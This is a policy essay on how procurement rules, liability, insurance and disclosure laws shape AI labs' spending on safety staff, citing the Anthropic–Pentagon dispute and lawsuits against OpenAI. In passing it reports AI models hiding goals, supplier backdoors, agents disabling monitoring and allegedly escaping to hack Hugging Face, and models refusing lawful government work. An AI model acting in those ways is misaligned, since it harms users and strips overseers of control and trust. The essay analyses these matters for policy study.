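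On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had announced no decision by early December.

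### When a supplier can shape its model

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in California contradicted this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

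The government has a better argument about what happens before delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage". In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude had already refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution.

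Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what a system will refuse to do.

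The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch most refusals. But a test could miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic has trained a model to hide a goal, and a supplier could in principle do the same to a model it sold to an army.

That danger exists with every supplier, including one that signs the "all lawful uses" term, because a contract doesn't show what happened in training. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable and opaque, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government told the California court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon.

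A buyer worried about hidden behaviour needs evidence about the model, such as tests for concealed goals, studies of its internal workings and secure records of its training. Alignment and interpretability researchers could produce this evidence. The "any lawful use" rule does not require anything they produce, but a purchasing condition that required this evidence would make them more valuable to any lab that sells to the military.

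### What the designation does to usage limits and the staff behind them

Before 2026, a lab that refused a contract term could expect to lose the contract, which for Anthropic was worth up to $100 million a year. Now such a lab could also lose sales to defence contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. Anthropic had an incentive to emphasise the damage in court, and its estimate included the effect of the wider ban that Lin later struck down.

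Cautious contractors have added to the pressure. The surviving ban covers Claude's use "as part of the performance" of a contract, but according to National Law Review, it is unclear whether this includes an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude. Contractors have to certify that they don't use Claude, so some may drop it altogether. Even before the courts ruled, one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a rival's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to defence, and more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

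Staff who write usage policies and negotiate them with military customers probably lose the most, because their work can now cost the company more than the sale is worth. Alignment researchers who train models to refuse dangerous requests are less exposed. The appeals court's reasoning covers their work too, but a lab needs that work for ordinary customers, who bring in nearly all the revenue. A lab could keep its safety teams as they are and sell the military a separate model with fewer refusals, as Anthropic partly did with Claude Gov.

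People who know the Pentagon become more valuable to AI labs. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security. Like Anthropic's lobbyists, she comes from government rather than technical safety research.

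OpenAI's contracts cast some doubt on the idea that the Pentagon punishes labs for setting any limits. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. If these limits are as binding as Anthropic's were, how a lab negotiates matters more than what it forbids. But the Pentagon gave up very little if they mostly repeat existing law. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater", though he had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. The wording OpenAI has published doesn't show whether its limits are as binding as Anthropic's or mostly restate the law.

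A lab may also get no credit for being flexible. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, which is unsympathetic to Anthropic, lists weapons development among the uses the company had allowed. Either the terms changed or Michael described them too broadly. If he described them too broadly, Anthropic was facing consequences for a restriction it didn't have.

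Keeping the limits also had commercial value because it could help Anthropic retain researchers. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and employees of rival labs had publicly backed its limits. The agreement was worth $100 million a year, less than Meta reportedly pays for two researchers like Matt Deitke. A lab that expected to lose several of its best people by dropping a limit could save money by refusing the contract, though nobody knows how many would have left Anthropic over this.

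Anthropic's capability research helped it too. In April, less than two months after the president's ban, senior White House officials were discussing its new Mythos model with Amodei. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. CNBC also reported that the military relied on Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Officials would have found a weaker model easier to give up. A lab that wants to defend its limits therefore has a reason to move people into capability research, which fits Amodei's strategy of staying at the frontier.

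### Rules that could pay for safety work

Some federal purchasing rules already create work that overlaps with safety. Anthropic had to meet strict security standards before agencies could put sensitive data into Claude, and in June 2025 it received FedRAMP High authorisation, the top level of the government's security programme for cloud services. To earn such approvals, a lab needs engineers who protect data and control access. Their work can make a model harder to steal, but it doesn't show whether the model will behave well.

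Guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. AI counts as high-impact if agencies rely mainly on its output for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies can hardly carry out these duties without information from the supplier, so labs have some reason to employ people who can provide it. However, the guidance exempts national security systems, which were at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

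Other proposals would favor suppliers based on their country of origin. In November 2026 the chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from federal contract work. The government has also restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek. Howard and Lerman (2026) describe this restriction in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* as a sign that officials are relying more on supply chain powers.

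The House chairs' proposal could protect sensitive work from foreign interference, but it would do little to move people into safety research. It would exclude Chinese developers even if they hired safety teams, and American developers wouldn't need to hire any to qualify. American labs would gain customers and could spend the extra money on anything. The proposal would do more for safety if it let contractors use only models that had passed specified tests, wherever the developer was based. But a test can miss a hidden flaw, and officials who distrust the Chinese government may still reject Chinese models that pass.

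### What certification changed in other industries

A testing requirement can lead suppliers to improve their work, as it has in computer security. Since 2002, American agencies have had to choose independently evaluated security products for national security systems. Most of these products went through the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory checks a product against stated security requirements. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that evaluations had found flaws and led some suppliers to improve how they developed software.

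The same auditors found that the programme lacked good measures of its effectiveness and that agencies couldn't always find an evaluated product that met their needs. An evaluation could cost a supplier hundreds of thousands of dollars and last more than a year. Much of the effort went into preparing documents for the evaluators, and a supplier might be selling a newer version of the product by the time it received the certificate.

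Delay would be a bigger problem for AI, because labs release new models every few months. A lab might also meet a similar condition mainly by hiring people to write documents. If 100 of the 150 posts in the earlier example went to these writers, only 50 of the added safety staff would examine models. A government could reduce the paperwork by testing models itself, but it would need its own experts, whom it can seldom pay as much as the labs do.

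Construction offers better evidence that customers copy a government's condition. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required new public buildings to meet LEED, a standard for environmentally friendly construction. In a 2014 paper, they found that private developers in those cities also adopted the standard more often, and that local suppliers invested more in green building expertise. Residents of cities that adopt such rules may already care more about the environment, so Simcoe and Toffel compared these cities with similar ones and used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the rules.

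A safety condition on government AI purchases would need to have a similar effect. A city paid only for its own buildings, but the architects and builders who learned the LEED standard could use it for other clients. A lab's testing staff could likewise examine the models it sells to everyone. But LEED also gave private developers a label they could show to tenants. AI customers have no safety label that means as much, and until they do, fewer of them are likely to insist on the government's condition.

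### How much leverage a small customer has

Government agencies account for less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which draws on the company's share prospectus. If this revenue were the Pentagon's only leverage, Anthropic could have refused the term and lost little income.

Investors seem to have thought the company could survive the loss. In May, three months after the president's order, Anthropic raised $65 billion and expected a valuation of $965 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Its stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. These sums don't show the designation was harmless, because Anthropic might have been worth more without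 the dispute. But the company kept both limits, so the pressure did not achieve what Hegseth had demanded in February.

The government has much more leverage when its condition also binds contractors. Suppose the lab that sells $300 million a year to the government also sells $2 billion a year to contractors, who may use only models that pass a safety test. The lab would then spend up to $1.15 billion a year on passing the test, compared with $150 million if only its sales to the government were at stake. The Pentagon imposed a condition on contractors to penalise a supplier for its limits, and it could do the same to reward good testing, although contractors would have to pay for the change.

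Officials can also act as regulators. In June, the Commerce Department's export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its newest models for every customer. A lab can give up a government buyer that accounts for 1 per cent of its sales, but the government can still interrupt the other 99 per cent. The lab therefore has to consider more than a contract's value when officials make demands about it.

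The government can also change its mind, which weakens any attempt to reward safety. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits for almost a year after it started using Claude Gov, then treated them as a threat to national security. A lab that builds a safety team to satisfy one defence secretary might find that the next one objects to the team's work. The lab would have good reason to meet a new condition with temporary staff and outside consultants until it knew the condition would last.

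## Liability and insurance for harm caused by AI models

A lab can reject a buyer's condition by giving up the sale, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. It can't opt out of a liability rule, but it can work out how many safety staff are worth hiring to avoid paying damages.

### How damages pay for safety staff

Suppose a lab's models have a 2 per cent chance this year of causing $24 billion of harm. If the lab must pay for all of it, its expected damages are $480 million. Each block of 50 safety staff costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. The first block saves $240 million, the second $120 million and the third $60 million. The lab therefore hires only 100 people, because the third block would cost more than it saves.

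The table gives the yearly saving from each block, in millions of dollars, for this lab and four variations on it. All the numbers are invented.

| The lab's position | First 50 staff | Next 50 | Third 50 | Staff hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | 240 | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| Can pay at most $15 billion | 150 | 75 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Pays in only a tenth of cases | 24 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Has $15 billion and a $20 billion insurance policy whose price follows the risk | 240 | 120 | 60 | 100 |
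| Has the same policy at a fixed price | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

A lab with $15 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so it ignores the last $9 billion of a $24 billion harm. The second block of staff would still prevent $120 million of expected harm, but it would save the lab only $75 million in expected damages.

Difficulty of proof can matter even more. Victims have to show that the model caused their loss, and often that the lab was careless. If they succeed in only a tenth of cases, the lab's expected damages fall to $48 million, and even the first block isn't worth hiring.

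Courts can make up for the cases that fail by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in the cases that succeed. If victims win a tenth of the time, awards of ten times the harm would restore the full incentive to prevent it. But for a harm of $24 billion, the award would be $240 billion, which few companies could pay. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation.

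The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts address the problem of unpayable sums by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that revealed a much larger risk. Suppose 24 minor accidents happen for every catastrophe. If a court adds $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the lab again expects to pay $480 million a year, in amounts it can afford. This could work even for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and most of the bill would depend on their estimate.

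A government could instead make the lab buy insurance. With a $20 billion policy and its own money, the lab in the example can pay the whole $24 billion. If the insurer lowers the premium as the lab hires safety staff, the lab hires 100 people again. If the insurer can't tell a careful lab from a careless one and charges both the same, the lab hires nobody, which is worse than having no insurance. Economists call this loss of care "moral hazard".

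A lab's incentive to hire safety staff also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, which courts often judge by the usual practice in the industry. If a court uses that test and 50 safety staff is normal, a lab with 50 owes nothing after an accident, and hiring another 50 would not reduce its liability. The negligence standard can bring a careless lab up to the industry's usual level, but it gives a lab little reason to go further.

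### When customers pay for the accidents

Many people use an AI model through another company's product, and that company often takes the blame when something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies would lose business or pay fines, while the provider would lose nothing directly.

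The provider still has some reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it invests before it negotiates its fees, and it negotiates with each agency separately, so it gets only part of what its work is worth to them. Suppose extra safety training costs $20 million and saves each of ten agencies $3 million, or $30 million in total. If the provider can recover only 40 per cent of that through its fees, it gets $12 million and doesn't do the training. With 20 agencies, it would get $24 million and do the training.

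The agencies can also train the model on their own data. In Tsoy's model, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, k is the amount the agency adds and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The size of b determines how much poor training costs, and β how quickly extra data helps. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits each agency's work less well than its own.

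If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 from an agency. An agency that wants the equivalent of 300 of its own examples therefore adds 200. If a regulator makes the provider use 40,000 examples, which are worth 200, each agency adds only 100 and the model is no safer than before. Total safety improves only when the provider uses more than 90,000 examples. A mild rule for providers may therefore only move safety work from customers to labs.

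In Tsoy's model, a stricter rule raises safety but also costs more. If an agency gains $5 million a year from its chatbot and the extra training costs $6 million, it will stop using the chatbot. The provider might also leave the market. Whether this is a loss depends on how much harm the chatbot was doing, but Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. The result is good evidence that strict standards can slow adoption, but not that they would make people worse off.

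Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and investment in safety doesn't rise. New liability can raise that investment if safety work can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the cost mainly makes the business less profitable and leaves less to spend on safety. So whether victims can make any company in the chain pay may matter more than which one pays.

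This reasoning holds only if companies have a contract that lets them pass on the cost. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophes and covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. It is therefore a better guide to how many people a lab will employ on routine safety training than to whether the lab will study loss of control.

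### When insurers can act as regulators

Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it takes precautions, or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when such efforts outweigh moral hazard and applies the answer to frontier AI.

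Trout first considers why companies would take too little care without insurance. The standard reason is limited assets. The most cover a company can buy seems to be about $20 billion, so Trout asks which AI developers could pay damages of that size. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI were uncertain cases in 2025. Anthropic's case is less uncertain now, since its stock market listing alone raised four times the $20 billion. Any of these companies could still fail after a large enough catastrophe.

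Trout concludes that limited assets aren't the main problem and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Other pressures seem stronger. Labs are racing for customers, who reward them for fixing frequent errors but hardly notice work to prevent rare disasters. A lab that pays for a safety discovery shares the benefit with its rivals. One lab's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry's.

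After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Operators have to join the inspection body to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect their premiums. Trout considers this one of the best examples of insurance improving safety. But Three Mile Island's owner already had liability insurance from a specialist company at the time, so insurance alone did not prevent the accident. The government could also take away an operator's licence, which makes it hard to say how much of the later improvement came from the insurer.

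Studies of pollution insurance are similarly mixed. Insurance seems to have reduced rare, serious accidents such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution. Trout thinks insurers make the most effort when a single policy could cost them a great deal, so he recommends a narrow insurance requirement for frontier AI.

| | Weak requirement | Stronger requirement |
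|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a company's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers from outside the company |

A captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, would do little to change the parent's behaviour. But banning captives could make cover expensive and large policies hard to get. Insurers told Trout they would charge about 6 to 10 per cent of the cover for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and might not offer one much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the labs to form a mutual and, if the labs won't, to force insurers to share the risk.

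At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost a lab $120 million to $200 million a year. In the hiring example, that would pay for 60 to 100 safety staff. But the premium gives the lab a reason to hire them only to the extent that becoming safer lowers it. If most of the price reflects the insurer's uncertainty about AI in general, the lab pays about the same however safe it is.

Insurers would struggle to set each lab's premium because there is almost no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, the technology changes quickly and most of the experts work at the labs. Trout replies that an insurer could still charge more for wider use of AI, which would discourage reckless expansion even if the insurer couldn't measure how careful each lab was. It could also require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with extra login checks. An insurer's worst mistakes would probably involve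 dangers it had never considered. Insurers were badly unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, though governments didn't foresee these events either.

A specialist insurer would need its own researchers. The company that insured Three Mile Island employs nuclear engineers, and Trout suggests that labs could lend engineers to a mutual. A mutual could probably pay researchers better than a government can, because the labs would fund it. Rival labs would also share the results of its research. But the labs would own the mutual, and under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers every lab has a reason to keep the industry's usual standard of care low, because a higher standard would make its customers liable more often. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

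Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI and would benefit if more companies insured against harm from AI. The company did not fund the research. The paper openly discusses failures, including cases in which insurers helped customers avoid liability without reducing harm.

### SB 1047 and the new European directive

California came close to enacting a liability law for frontier models when its legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

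The state's attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, a first penalty would have been at most $100 million, the cost of 50 safety staff in the hiring example, but damages for a catastrophe would have been far larger.

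SB 1047 also addressed two ways a developer could avoid paying for harm. It would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its users, although Tsoy's model suggests that a developer could still have raised its fees. It would also have let courts make related companies pay if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. As Anthropic had suggested, legislators amended the bill before the final vote to limit the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm.

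Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California passed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure, so victims of AI harm there still depend on general law.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes a developer liable to consumers for harm from a defect, even if the developer was careful. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of personal data. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

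The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A judge can order a company to produce evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that its product was defective. In a case so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect or its link to the harm if the victim shows that it is likely. If rules like these raised the share of cases that victims win from a tenth to half, the lab in the hiring example would employ 50 safety staff instead of none.

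The directive would have done little about an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and a developer isn't liable for a model it hasn't put on the market or into service. Developers can also usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may protect them when a model fails in a way researchers don't yet understand. A separate European proposal would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

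### Lawsuits against AI companies in the United States

American courts are deciding how far older laws apply to AI. Most private suits against OpenAI concern people who talked to ChatGPT for a long time before they or someone else came to harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and blames misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

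The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, say that ChatGPT gave their daughter a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. She died in February 2026. A medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy and found a low level of the drug in her body. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that these findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused the death. The conversation records may help her parents show what ChatGPT wrote, but the parents also have to show that she would have lived without the plan.

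Liability has most to add to market incentives when a user harms someone else. James Gates survived a poisoning and alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan it, including doses suited to his weight, according to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* (2026). Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Gates never agreed to OpenAI's terms or chose to use its product for this, so a market in which customers pay more for safer models would have done little to protect him.

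Three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University may help settle whether a chatbot is legally a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. In one of the suits, OpenAI also said that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that ChatGPT isn't a product, victims will find it much harder to use American product liability law, just as Europe extends its own product liability law to software.

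State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states mainly accuse the company of false claims about safety. One example is OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give more of its computing power to safety research. A state that sues over deception can point to a broken promise, which is often easier to prove than the cause of a death.

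California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major lab had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single the company out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

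Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. They would reach $100 million only if the court found 40,000 violations, perhaps by counting misled users separately. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he describes. The order could affect hiring more than the penalties would, because OpenAI would need engineers to carry it out whether or not their work saved the company money.

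On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division under California's law on unfair business practices. They want the court to ban development of the most dangerous systems until developers can control them safely, according to Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată*. Such an order would make further capability research depend on safety research. But the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge to stop five companies' work because of harm that mostly hasn't happened yet, under a law meant mainly to protect consumers and competitors. The court had not ruled on the request at the time of Mediafax's report.

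So far, the lawsuits have probably done most to raise the value of people who work on ChatGPT's effects on its users, such as mental health and child safety specialists. The California and nonprofit cases give labs more reason to hire people who contain and monitor models. Few plaintiffs seek compensation as large as the cost of a long research programme on systems smarter than people.

### Whether labs would hire lawyers instead

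A company can reduce what it pays for harm by making its models safer or by defending itself better in court. Legal defence has a great advantage over safety work because the company can hire most of its lawyers after an accident. Suppose the lab in the hiring example could halve its damages by spending $500 million on its defence. Since the chance of an accident is only 2 per cent a year, the expected cost of the defence is $10 million a year and the expected saving is $240 million.

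Good lawyers also make safety staff less valuable to a lab by reducing the damages that safety work could prevent. If lawyers halve the damages, the lab saves $120 million from the first 50 safety staff and only $60 million from the next 50, so it hires 50 instead of 100. If they could cut the damages to a quarter, it would hire no safety staff. Lawyers seldom come from safety teams, so the lab funds fewer research posts rather than turning researchers into lawyers.

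Trout calls this kind of legal manoeuvring the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and gives cyber insurance as an example. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often take charge of investigations after a data breach, and may tell the investigators not to write a report in case it reaches the victims' lawyers. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next breach. A lab that handled model failures this way would be a poor place to do safety research.

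Clearer rules would leave lawyers less to argue about. Under strict liability, a lab gains nothing by disputing how careful it was, and a law can specify who pays for particular accidents. Lawyers could still contest whether the model caused the harm, which is the central dispute in several of the ChatGPT cases. Strict liability would probably help more with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where OpenAI itself traced the intrusion to its models.

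Liability could also discourage a lab from looking for faults. Suppose victims would win a tenth of their cases if nobody had studied a danger, but all of them if they could obtain a study showing that the lab knew about it. The study would let the lab halve the chance of an accident, but it would raise expected damages from $48 million to $240 million, so a lab that cared only about damages would not commission it.

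An employee who writes down a safety concern may help to prevent an accident but also strengthen a later case against the company. The Associated Press reported that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own finding that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. The eight states' complaints use warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers.

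A rule that makes the lab pay whether or not it knew of the danger would solve much of this problem. In the example, the study would then reduce expected damages from $480 million to $240 million, so the lab would want it. Courts can also treat ignorance as a fault. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, so failing to look would not have protected it from liability. Insurers could refuse to cover a lab that didn't test its models, and reporting duties could require the lab to share what it found.

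None of these replies fully protects research that goes beyond what the law requires. The European defence for undiscoverable defects weakens as testing improves, so a lab that invents a better test may expose itself and its rivals to more claims. The lab may still want the test if it helps get the next model released, but studies of remote dangers rarely help with a release.

Lawsuits over broken promises have a similar drawback because they can encourage labs to promise less. OpenAI could have avoided one of the states' complaints by giving its safety researchers the computing power it had promised, or by never making the promise. Other labs can avoid such complaints either way, and promising less is cheaper unless the law also requires them to state what they will do.

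## Disclosure rules, required safety teams and outside auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. These developers can no longer avoid penalties by promising nothing, but they can still promise very little because they write the plans themselves.

Rules that make labs publish facts about their safety work could move people towards that work, because customers, investors and job applicants can then reward the labs that do it well. Rules that require labs to employ staff or hire outside auditors to check their models would create safety jobs directly, even if nobody else reads the results.

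### Why labs don't volunteer the facts

In theory, careful labs should publish their safety spending even if no rule requires it. Suppose three labs spend 12, 6 and 3 per cent of their research compute on safety, and customers prefer careful labs but don't know which lab spends which share. If all three stay silent, customers assume that each spends the average, 7 per cent, so the first lab gains by publishing its 12. Customers then assume that the other two average 4.5, so the second lab publishes its 6. Only the third stays silent, and customers can infer that it spends the least.

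The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this logic in 1981. It holds only if readers trust the figures and treat silence as a bad sign. In experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players often withheld bad numbers, and the other players weren't suspicious enough when they did. AI customers also can't easily check a lab's figure, since even Anthropic's 6 per cent came from its own classifier. A disclosure rule can help with both problems by forbidding silence and penalising false statements.

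The reward must also be large enough to cover the cost of staff. In the liability example, 50 safety staff cost $100 million a year. If a lab has $20 billion in sales and keeps half of each extra dollar, a better safety record would have to raise sales by 1 per cent to justify hiring them for this reason alone.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Whistleblower protection |
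|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Yes, and employees can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar, but 72 hours for incidents; register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the act |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
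| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 | None for developers; auditors must meet independence standards | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | For auditors' own staff |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Publish a summary of training data; for the riskiest models, assess risks and report serious incidents to regulators | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under a separate EU directive |

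The three state transparency laws are very similar, partly because New York amended its act to match California's (Davis Polk, 2026). Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws in effect set a national standard, since a lab is unlikely to build a separate model for each state.

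A published framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophic, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. None of the three states requires a lab to publish how many safety staff it has or what share of its compute they get. The EU's code of practice, which labs can follow to show that they comply with the European rules, comes closer by calling for a lab's leaders to give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. But it sets no amounts, and Meta declined to sign it.

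Much of what labs report stays secret. New York and Illinois will publish only anonymised incident totals, so customers won't be able to avoid a lab that had an incident. The definition of an incident is also narrow. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the harm must come from a catastrophic risk, or a model must have deceived its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it's doubtful that such a law would have required a report. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since asked experts whether the state should extend reporting to loss-of-control events, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

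The state penalties are small for a frontier lab. If a safety post costs $2 million a year, as in the liability example, a first fine would pay for half a post. New York's legislature originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, enough for 750 posts, though regulators would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for a late document.

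The laws may therefore create few new safety jobs at the leading labs. New York's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The laws will probably affect these labs mainly by making it harder to drop a practice when competition gets fiercer. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, likewise presented the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law so that every company would face the same terms.

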